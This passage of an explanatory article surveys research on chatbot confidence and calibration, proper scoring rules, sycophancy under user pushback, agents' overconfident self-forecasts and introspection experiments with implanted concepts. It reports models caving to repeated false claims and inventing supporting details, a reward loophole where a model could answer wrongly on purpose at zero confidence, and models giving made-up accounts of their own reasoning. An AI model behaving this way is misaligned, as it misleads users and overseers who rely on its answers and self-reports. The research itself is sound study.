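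Some newer evaluations do penalise errors. The net score in Claude Mythos Preview's system card subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than no penalty, but say 50% isn't appropriate for every question, because a wrong guess about a lift's maximum load is far more dangerous than one about an acronym. ConfidenceBench scores the confidence itself. But the vast majority of popular evaluations still use right-or-wrong grading, according to the 2026 article.

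### Rewards that favour confident answers

Besides graders, training on human preferences can push a chatbot towards confidence. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

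In a review of earlier work, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a 2025 finding by Jixuan Leng and colleagues that reward models often favoured highly confident responses whether or not they were correct. The review also describes another explanation, by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues, that training on preferences concentrates a model's probability on the preferred answer at the expense of others that may also be right. Leng's explanation best fits overconfident wording and Xiao's best fits overconfident token probabilities, so both could be true.

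A biased reward model can't be the only cause. Nakkiran and colleagues tested a version of Mistral 7B that was overconfident even though it had been trained directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

Overconfidence can also arise without training on human preferences. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with known solutions, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions about supplied passages, and its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When asked for its confidence afterwards, it had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always reported 100% confidence would get the same scores, because its confidence would be 37 points above its accuracy and would be the same for right and wrong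 answers.

On six other tests, its accuracy was 53.9% and its ECE was 0.46, which is again consistent with a model giving 100% confidence nearly every time. The base model was slightly less overconfident on those tests, with an ECE of 0.40.

### A penalty that makes accurate confidence the best report

A developer who wants accurate percentages needs a reward that depends on them. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, has the right property, because its expected value is lowest when the model reports its actual chance of being right. For a chance $p$ and a reported confidence $r$, the expected penalty is

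$$C(r) = p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Suppose the chance of being right is 0.7. Reporting 0.95 costs

$$0.7 \times 0.05^2 + 0.3 \times 0.95^2 = 0.2725$$

on average, while reporting 0.7 costs

$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

The model does better by reporting 0.7, even though 0.95 would cost less whenever the answer turned out to be right.

Some penalties that look sensible would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the reported probability and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.3 for reporting 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability always gets the best expected score.

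A penalty for inaccurate confidence has a loophole, however. A model could deliberately give a wrong answer, report 0% confidence and pay no penalty. Damani and colleagues closed this loophole by adding a point for a right answer, so the expected reward becomes

$$p - C(r) = p^2 - (r-p)^2$$

If the model accurately reports an answer's chance $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p^2$. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49, a guess with a 10% chance earns 0.01, and a deliberate error earns nothing. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that chance accurately.

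The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it would leave the loophole open. A guess with a 10% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.23, so the model would do better to give an answer that was certain to be wrong.

This reward trains a model to give a confidence level with every answer rather than abstain. An app could still withhold answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold, with a higher threshold for medical questions than for trivia.

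### Training on the new reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 questions that normally require facts from two passages. They removed one necessary passage from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had incomplete evidence. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward only for right answers, and a separate model to predict when that copy was right. The results for six other tests, on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, are averages.

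| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | ECE, same kind of question | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

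The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also improved discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50 for the model trained on right answers only. On the other tests, the AUROC was 0.68 and calibration was much better than in the base model, but the ECE was still large at 0.21.

The removed passages may explain part of the difference. A model can learn to lower its confidence when a passage it needs is missing, but a question about an obscure fact contains no such cue. The model may also have learned how often it is right on one kind of question, which is less useful for other kinds.

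In a second experiment, with mathematics problems, the ECE was 0.10 with the new reward, compared with 0.26 with the reward for right answers only. Before the main training, the researchers also showed one version of the model 500 written examples of how to analyse its uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell significantly, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it knew.

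Accurate confidence can also improve answers. When the model answered a question several times, giving more weight to its more confident attempts made the final answer more accurate. The training also made the model less likely to give high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) lists several related methods from other groups, including ConfTuner and ADVICE. ConfTuner adapts the Brier score to training on examples. ADVICE trains models to base their confidence on the answer they gave, because its developers found that models' stated confidence often hardly depends on that answer. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Beier Luo and colleagues instead use the base model's calibrated probabilities to guide corrections to the post-trained model.

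### A negative result

Cacioli tested whether a small model could learn accurate confidence from its own record of right and wrong answers. In April 2026 he reported that his original plan had failed. He had registered the plan in advance, including a rule for when to stop, so he couldn't quietly replace it with a more successful one.

Gemma 3 4B gave nearly the highest possible confidence for 97.7% of its trivia answers. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 training questions ten times each. He converted the number of right answers to each question into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to give its most common answer with that confidence. To avoid teaching it false answers, he trained it only on the 1,107 questions for which its most common answer was right.

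The AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. Cacioli had excluded the questions that the model usually got wrong, which also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. The remaining confidence targets were mostly 95%, so the model could do well in training by always outputting 95%.

He then put the excluded questions back, which was not part of the registered plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the confidence targets between questions, the AUROC stayed at 0.501, so the improvement didn't come merely from learning a new format. But the model now used only two confidence levels, 95% and 5%. Its answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3%. The model's confidence now separated right from wrong answers much better, but each number was still off by about 17 or 18 points.

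Accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points, perhaps because the model had trained on many of its own wrong answers. But accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is surprising because the training contained only trivia. The model's answers had become shorter and changed format, and Cacioli says the result needs replication.

Cacioli's experiment shows that training only on correct answers, though a reasonable precaution, can make a model's confidence less informative. It doesn't show that the reward used by Damani and colleagues would fail. Their model kept producing wrong answers during training and received a higher reward for giving them low confidence, so it had the examples that Cacioli's filter removed. They also used a larger model and ten times as many questions.

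### What remains after correction

After training with the new reward, Qwen2.5-7B was well calibrated on familiar questions but still got 37.9% of them wrong. Its AUROC of 0.69 means that, in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one would have higher confidence roughly three times out of ten. A user who saw 90% confidence next to a date would have a better idea of the risk, but would still need to check the date if a mistake could be harmful.

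Calibration is also least certain on unfamiliar questions, where users need it most. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory applies to questions like those in the training data, and Damani and colleagues' model had an error seven times as large on other tests. Developers could train on more subjects, but no training set covers everything people ask. A chatbot might be well calibrated about drug approvals in the United States but overconfident about those in a country that rarely appears in its training data.

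## How a conversation raises or lowers a model's confidence

If a chatbot says Leqembi was approved in July, a user might reply, "Are you sure? I thought it was January." Some chatbots apologise and switch to January, even after stating 95% confidence in July. Others defend their answer, sometimes when it is wrong. The same model can do either, because the text it continues includes both its earlier answer, which raises its confidence in July, and the user's objection, which lowers it.

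*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured the two effects separately. It preceded the study that traced Gemma's confidence to a line break.

### An answer shown or hidden

The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They calculated its confidence from its token probabilities. A second prompt then gave it advice from a fictional language model, described as right 50 to 100% of the time. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, contradicted it or was blank. Because the researchers had invented the adviser, they could vary the advice and its stated accuracy as they liked.

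Gemma then gave a final answer. In half of the trials, the researchers left its first answer visible, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". This experiment wouldn't work on people, because they remember what they chose.

Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see that answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. When the advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma changed it 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Seeing its answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer was no new evidence.

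Gemma wasn't just copying what it saw. When it only had to pick the even number out of two and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. When they said the visible answer came from another model, Gemma switched about as often whether or not it could see the answer. It therefore seems to favour its own answers in particular, as the models did when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved answers between the user's turn and the assistant's.

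GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

### What a correct revision looks like

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a model should have after hearing advice. Let $c$ be its confidence in its first answer and $a$ the adviser's chance of being right. If there are two options and the adviser picks the other one, the model's confidence should become

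$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,a}$$

Suppose a model is 80% confident that Leqembi's full approval came in July rather than January, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says January. The new confidence in July is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

The model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. If the adviser had said July, the model's confidence should have risen to 90%. If the adviser is right only half the time, the model's confidence should stay at 80%. With two options, a model should switch only if the adviser's chance of being right is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

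When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, advice that agreed with that answer raised its confidence only 1.1 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, but advice that disagreed lowered it 2.58 times as much. In the Leqembi example, a drop 2.58 times as large as it should be would take the model's confidence from 80% to 37%, and it would switch its answer to January.

Kumaran and colleagues also looked for the confidence level at which Gemma began to resist opposing advice. The table compares that level with the one given by Bayes' rule, again with the first answer hidden.

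| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence above which a model should keep its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, Gemma often gave up an answer it was 70% sure of when given advice no more accurate than a coin toss.

In an ordinary chat the first answer is always visible, so both effects occur together, and in the experiment they partly cancelled out. When Gemma received opposing advice, its final confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low if that answer was hidden, but about 9 points too high if it was visible. A model can therefore look fairly balanced on average while making two large errors, and a change in the wording or source of the objection could make either error outweigh the other. The experiment also gave Gemma the adviser's accuracy, information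 a chatbot doesn't have about its user.

### The same false claim fifty times

When a user repeats that the approval came in January, the repetition adds no evidence. A model that counted each repetition as a new opinion would be badly misled. Suppose it starts out 99.9% sure that a claim is false, and treats each repetition as coming from an independent adviser who is right 55% of the time. After 50 repetitions, Bayes' rule would leave it only about 4% sure that the claim is false.

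Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how repetition affects chatbots in a 2026 article in *Scientific Reports*. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports that the team wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single chat. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the seven models tested, affirmed 3 of the statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time.

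Over all 50 repetitions, GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its responses and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 0.08%, or four responses out of 5,000, and the other four models were below 1.5%. The newer models were much more resistant than GPT-3.5, though all seven are now old.

Some models switched back and forth between answers. Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 did this in 34 of its 100 chats, so the final answer a user got could depend on when they stopped asking. Models were somewhat more likely to affirm obscure claims, which, according to Hedrih, made up 18% of the statements but 23.4% of the affirmations.

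The researchers also tried a series of 33 increasingly forceful prompts, ending in insults. Most models resisted fairly well, but Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* says DeepSeek-R1 affirmed false statements 22.2% of the time, up from 1% with simple repetition. Part of that increase may not reflect real agreement, because the model often replied sarcastically and the researchers couldn't always tell what it meant.

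Most of the statements contradicted widely known facts, so the low rates may not apply to claims about lesser-known ones. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a test with less obvious falsehoods, such as a reference to Hitler in *Good Will Hunting*. When asked directly, a chatbot will most likely answer that the film has no such scene, but many models agreed that it did after the user nudged them, and invented one. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the falsehoods nearly half the time, while Claude was the most resistant.

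### "Are you sure?"

Asking a model "Are you sure?" gives it no alternative answer and no evidence. *Certainty robustness* (2026), from the company TELUS Digital, measured the effect of asking this after models answered each of 200 questions. Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 right answers to 174, correcting seven wrong answers and abandoning two right ones. Another model fell from 133 right answers to 67.

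These counts show that a user can learn little from Gemini's reply to a challenge. Before the challenge, 84.5% of its answers were right. Of the answers it stood by, about 87% were right, only about three points more. It changed few answers, but those it changed had usually been wrong.

The other model's retractions were much less useful. It must have retracted at least 66 right answers, and it had given only 67 wrong ones, so about half or more of the answers it retracted were right. An apology is therefore weak evidence of a mistake when the user doesn't know which kind of model they are talking to.

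In real conversations, the question may be evidence that the answer is wrong, since people probably ask it more often when an answer looks wrong. Suppose users ask it after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A model that was 80% confident should then lower its confidence to 57%. But if the chatbot lowers its confidence only because the user has doubts, the user learns nothing new.

*Not One Belief* (October 2026) found that challenges without any content made models abandon right answers but didn't correct wrong ones. Asking again didn't correct them either. This conflicts somewhat with Gemini's seven corrections. A second attempt might help more with questions that require reasoning, where the model can find a mistake, than with facts it never learned. The paper also separated the effect of the user's disagreement from that of the alternative answer they proposed, and found that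 for short factual answers the proposed answer had almost all of the effect. "I thought it was January" is therefore riskier than "I don't think that's right", because it gives the model a specific wrong answer to adopt.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

A language model can write a plausible argument for almost anything, so an objection with reasons can look like stronger evidence than it is. *Who Flips?* (2026) used such arguments to test models without putting social pressure on them. The researchers first told a model to argue for a wrong option on a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked a model the same question and, after it answered, presented the argument as reasoning that supported another choice.

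Seven leading models abandoned correct answers in 17.5% to 97.3% of these cases, although the arguments contained no new verified facts. In some versions, the model itself had written the argument in the earlier session. A user can't tell from a chatbot's fluent concession whether it has found a real mistake.

Longer persuasion can also mislead a capable model. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 27% under sustained misleading persuasion. The paper also tested whether models accept valid corrections, since a model could do well on the first test by never changing its answer. For example, a chatbot that had learned the wrong month for Leqembi's approval should correct it when a user pastes in the FDA's press release.

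### Training on user approval

Researchers call the tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and it probably comes partly from post-training. If people prefer replies that give in to their objections, a reward model trained on their choices will score those replies higher, just as it can score confident wording higher. *Not One Belief* credits Sharma and colleagues with showing that sycophancy is common in commercial assistants and tracing it partly to human judgments that reward agreement. It also cites Wei and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy by training on simple artificial examples.

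Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this training may also explain why Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight, but they didn't test the idea. Sycophancy alone doesn't explain their results very well. A tendency to agree should also have led Gemma to give too much weight to advice that supported its answer, and it hardly did. The advice also came from another model, so following it wouldn't obviously please the user. Kumaran and colleagues propose comparing models with and without training on human preferences to measure how much of the effect that training causes.

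### When a second look helps

Asking a model to check its work can still help. In the third part of the Arizona study, the researchers pasted responses in which a model had affirmed a false statement into new chats with the same model. According to Digital Trends, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had only four to correct.

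The new chat removed both the repeated claim and the model's earlier agreement with it, so the model had no previous answer to stay consistent with. That is a good reason to check an answer in a new chat rather than at the end of a long argument. However, the models had the knowledge to reject most of these falsehoods, and a new chat can't supply a fact that a model never learned, such as an approval date.

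A search-enabled assistant can reread its sources, which are a better basis for a second answer than its first one. If it has cited the psychiatry news page for a January approval, the user could ask which of the two approvals that date belongs to. A note further down the page gives the date of the update, and the assistant may have overlooked it. If the assistant changes its answer and quotes the note, the user can check the reason for the change.

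Rereading the same page won't help a chatbot if its search missed the right one. In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, failed searches caused far more errors than misread pages. Asking a chatbot to search for the FDA's own announcement is therefore likely to be more useful than asking "Are you sure?"

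## What a model knows about its own abilities and inner workings

A user who has argued with a chatbot about Leqembi's approval date might next ask how often it gets drug dates right and how it arrived at this one. A model can answer both questions sensibly without any special knowledge of itself. For example, anyone who has read about chatbots could guess that they do better on famous drugs than on obscure ones.

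Researchers therefore compare a model's self-reports with what an outsider could work out about it. Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without observing your own behaviour. A model would have something similar if it predicted its own behaviour better than another model could from the same record of that behaviour.

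In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal state than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less.

Researchers tested whether models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A model that names its temperature correctly seems to be reporting something internal, and would seem to meet the looser definition of introspection that Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* But the models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models. Text written at a high temperature tends to be more erratic, so any reader can make the same guess.

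### Forecasts before and during a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models weren't generally better at this, although among the Claude models they tended to be.

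The researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, so a model should accept only contracts it has more than a 50% chance of solving. Half of the contracts were beyond the models' ability, and the researchers instructed the models to learn from earlier failures.

At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became only somewhat less confident, but it learned to decline about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their forecasts, so the forecasts were the main problem.

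The contracts don't test self-knowledge very strictly, because Barkan and colleagues drew them from tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed. A model only had to recognise which tasks were hard, so another model's forecast could have worked just as well.

In a third experiment, the researchers asked the models for a new forecast after every step of a longer task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident.

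*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made before, during and after 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, running on the same model as the agent that did the work, made the forecasts. Before the attempt it could read the existing code, and afterwards it also saw the finished solution. In one version it had to look for bugs before giving its forecast. The table shows average forecasts, some calculated from the reported overconfidence.

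| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Forecast after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed, so its seemingly cautious forecast of 17% did not help identify failures.

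Seeing the finished solution didn't help either. In one task, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible solution, it raised the figure to 82%, but the solution failed. Across all tasks, forecasts made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, though within the margin of error.

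An outsider with a record of past results could do better than the models' own forecasts. Forecasting a model's actual success rate for every task would give a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' forecasts before the attempt had higher, and therefore worse, scores of 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. The comparison slightly favors the outsider, who would have to estimate the success rate from earlier tasks. A constant forecast also can't show which tasks will fail, while GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude could predict this to a small extent.

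Models don't always rate their own work higher than another model's. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions a 74% chance of being right and Gemini's a 51% chance, but Gemini gave its own solutions 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. So the tendency to favour one's own answer, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured on multiple-choice questions, can't explain all of the overconfidence.

### Judging a performance afterwards

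People often learn how good they are at a task by doing it. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots do too, using a game in which players guess what a sketch shows. After a practice round with feedback, the players predicted how many of the next 20 sketches they would recognise. They then guessed all 20 without feedback and estimated how many they had got right.

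Before the game, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognise 10.0 on average. It recognised only 0.9, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.4. ChatGPT-4 predicted 13.2, recognised 12.5 and afterwards estimated 16.1. The human players predicted 13.1, recognised 12.4 and afterwards estimated 12.9. Their estimates became slightly more accurate after the game, while those of both chatbots became less accurate.

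These chatbots date from 2024, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model or task. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted it would get 14.1 of 22 trivia questions right, got 16.2 and afterwards estimated 15.1. Human players got 11.5 right, and their estimates became less accurate, falling from 11.2 beforehand to 9.7 afterwards.

Users more often ask a general question, such as "Are you good at drug approval dates?" *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill at a described task was a comparatively unreliable guide to how well it did. A model's performance also varied widely between tasks that used the same data. Even an honest general answer might therefore do little to help the user judge whether the model will get a particular date right.

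### What training text can say about a new model

A model's general idea of its own abilities may come partly from its training text, which is a poor guide. Developers collect the pretraining text before the model exists, so any chatbots it describes are earlier ones. Post-training then changes what the new model can do. For example, Damani and colleagues' training made Qwen2.5-7B much more accurate on questions about supplied passages, and its pretraining data could not have included that result.

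Developers can tell a new model about itself during post-training or in the instructions that accompany a conversation. The model can then repeat the description without checking it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a "transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to.

Outdated text can't fully explain the poor forecasts, though. Earlier models were mostly weaker, so a model that took their results as its own should underestimate itself, but most of the models in these tests overestimated themselves. Imitation of confident writing and post-training that rewards confidence would better explain the overestimates.

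### Predicting its own behaviour

A model might be poor at estimating its success rate and still have some ability to predict its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of that behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, so it seemed to have information that the records didn't contain.

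Models had this advantage only for some kinds of behaviour. When the behaviour involved a long answer, they sometimes did no better than guessing the most common outcome. They also had no advantage in predicting when they would give in to a user's opinion. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate its own answer internally, which would work only for short answers.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for a similar ability in 21 open models and didn't find it. They tested grammar and word prediction because the probability a model gives to a piece of text directly measures what it has learned about language. They asked each model questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, then compared its answers with its own probabilities and those of a nearly identical model. If a model could introspect,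 its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than the other model's, but they didn't.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict their own behavior. Researchers still disagree about models without such training. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) found that models were generally poor at predicting which questions they would find hard or refuse to answer, and that larger models weren't consistently better. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, but that this ability doesn't readily carry over from one task to another.

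### Implanted concepts

In ordinary conversation, researchers can't tell whether a model's report of an internal state is real or invented. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this problem by inserting a known concept into the model's activations and asking the model whether it detected anything.

Lindsey used the same steering technique as the studies of confidence, but with the activations for a concept such as "dust". He told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network and asked whether it detected anything, then added the concept's activations while Claude processed the question. To pass, Claude had to name the concept, but it had to report an injected thought before mentioning it, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own text.

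Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an implanted concept, it never claimed to detect one. Implanting a concept also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

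Opus 4.1 also seemed to use its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write something. When Lindsey inserted an out-of-place "bread" into its reply, the model called the word an accident. It accepted the word as intentional if he had also implanted the concept of bread in its activations beforehand.

Even in successful trials, Claude may have invented most of what it said about the experience. It described some concepts as standing out unnaturally and sometimes claimed an emotional response, but the experiment can only confirm that it detected and named the concept.

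### What the models detect

Other groups have reproduced the main result in open models, but they disagree about what it means. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed to detect anything when there was no implanted concept. At the best layers, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of the concepts and Llama up to 31.7%, but Qwen correctly named no more than 13.9% and Llama no more than 12.9%.

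When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses weren't related to the right concept, which suggests it didn't have partial access to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

They also found that implanting a concept could make Qwen claim things that were obviously false. With one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. But at some layers it reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims, so the effect does seem real.

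*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the distinction between detecting a concept and naming it, since largely different components of Gemma 3 27B handled the two tasks. One group of features made the model answer "no" by default when asked whether it detected an implanted concept, and signs of such a concept suppressed that group.

The ability to detect concepts also seems to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another open model, the ability appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but not after training on example answers alone. Part of post-training may hide this ability. When the researchers suppressed the activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.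 A chatbot's denial that it noticed anything may therefore be a habit it learned in training.

Such denials are weak evidence in any case. Suppose half of all trials contain an implanted concept, and a model detects 53.9% of them without false alarms, as Qwen did at its best layer. A "yes" would be very reliable, but after a "no" there would still be a 32% chance that the trial contained a concept.

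Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even a correct "yes" shows introspection. In some trials, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models were also given the option of answering that the prompt had been manipulated, neither could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart, so they may simply be reacting to anything irregular.

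Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard, under which a model must represent facts about its own internal state. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would often be right, but few people would call that introspection.

Lindsey has some evidence against the view that models confuse implanted concepts with text. In a separate test, Claude models could often copy a sentence correctly and also name a concept implanted while they processed the sentence. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on Claude because only Anthropic has access to its activations. They claim only that success at Lindsey's task isn't enough to prove that models can introspect, not that models lack this ability.

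The results can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy at detecting implanted concepts from 75.2% to 37.9%, but the same document helped a Qwen model. Telling a chatbot to introspect carefully may therefore not make its report more accurate.

### Explanations of how a model found an answer

Users often ask how a chatbot arrived at its answer. For a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers. The model described the method that schools teach, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The steps the researchers traced inside the model were different.

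The model gave a good explanation of how to add. Its training text contains many explanations of addition that people wrote, and the model can produce another one without access to its own calculation. None of that text describes the model's own method, so a model can learn to add and to explain addition as two unconnected skills.

An explanation can likewise describe a sound method that the model didn't use. If a chatbot without search says it chose July for Leqembi's approval because the FDA is the most reliable source, that is a good reason. But the model may have produced July because that date was more frequent in its training text, and it has no record of which pages it learned the date from. The quality of the reasoning can help a user judge the answer, but it isn't evidence of how the model reached the answer.

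Lindsey proposes a stricter requirement, that a model's description of an internal state should change if the state changes. His experiments, and those in which Kumaran and colleagues transferred a stored confidence signal between answers, suggest that some reports meet it. So one example from arithmetic doesn't show that models invent every explanation. People also make up explanations of their own behaviour, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977.

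A model that writes out its working can describe those steps later by rereading them. This can be useful, but it isn't privileged access, because the user can read the same text.

### How far self-knowledge extends

The evidence best supports the view that models have limited self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Some models can detect some changes to their activations, and some can predict their own short answers better than an outsider can. Neither ability lets a model reliably explain how it arrived at a date.

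Models' access to their training history is even more doubtful. Lederman and Mahowald describe work by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models trained to behave in a certain way, such as making risky decisions, could describe that tendency when asked. This is a real form of self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that the models can identify which documents or examples produced the tendency. In work by Slocum and colleagues, a model usually couldn't even identify the false fact that its recent training had implanted.

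Nobody has demonstrated that a model knows its overall error rate either. That rate depends on which questions people ask, and the model's weights don't record the wrong answers it gives in ordinary use. Developers can train a model to estimate which questions it will answer correctly. Models did this well in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), but their estimates were poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks. A chatbot would need results from a test on drug approval dates to say how often it gets them right, and anyone else with those results could give the same answer.

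## What it is worth to ask a chatbot whether it is trustworthy

A user who has no test results on a chatbot's accuracy about drug approval dates might ask it, "Can I trust you?" The reply's value as evidence depends on how much more often a reliable chatbot would give it than an unreliable one would.

### How far a "yes" moves the estimate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of chatbots are reliable about drug approval dates. When a user asks whether they are reliable, the reliable ones say "yes" 98% of the time and the unreliable ones 95% of the time, because post-training taught both to sound helpful. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a chatbot is reliable after it has said "yes" is

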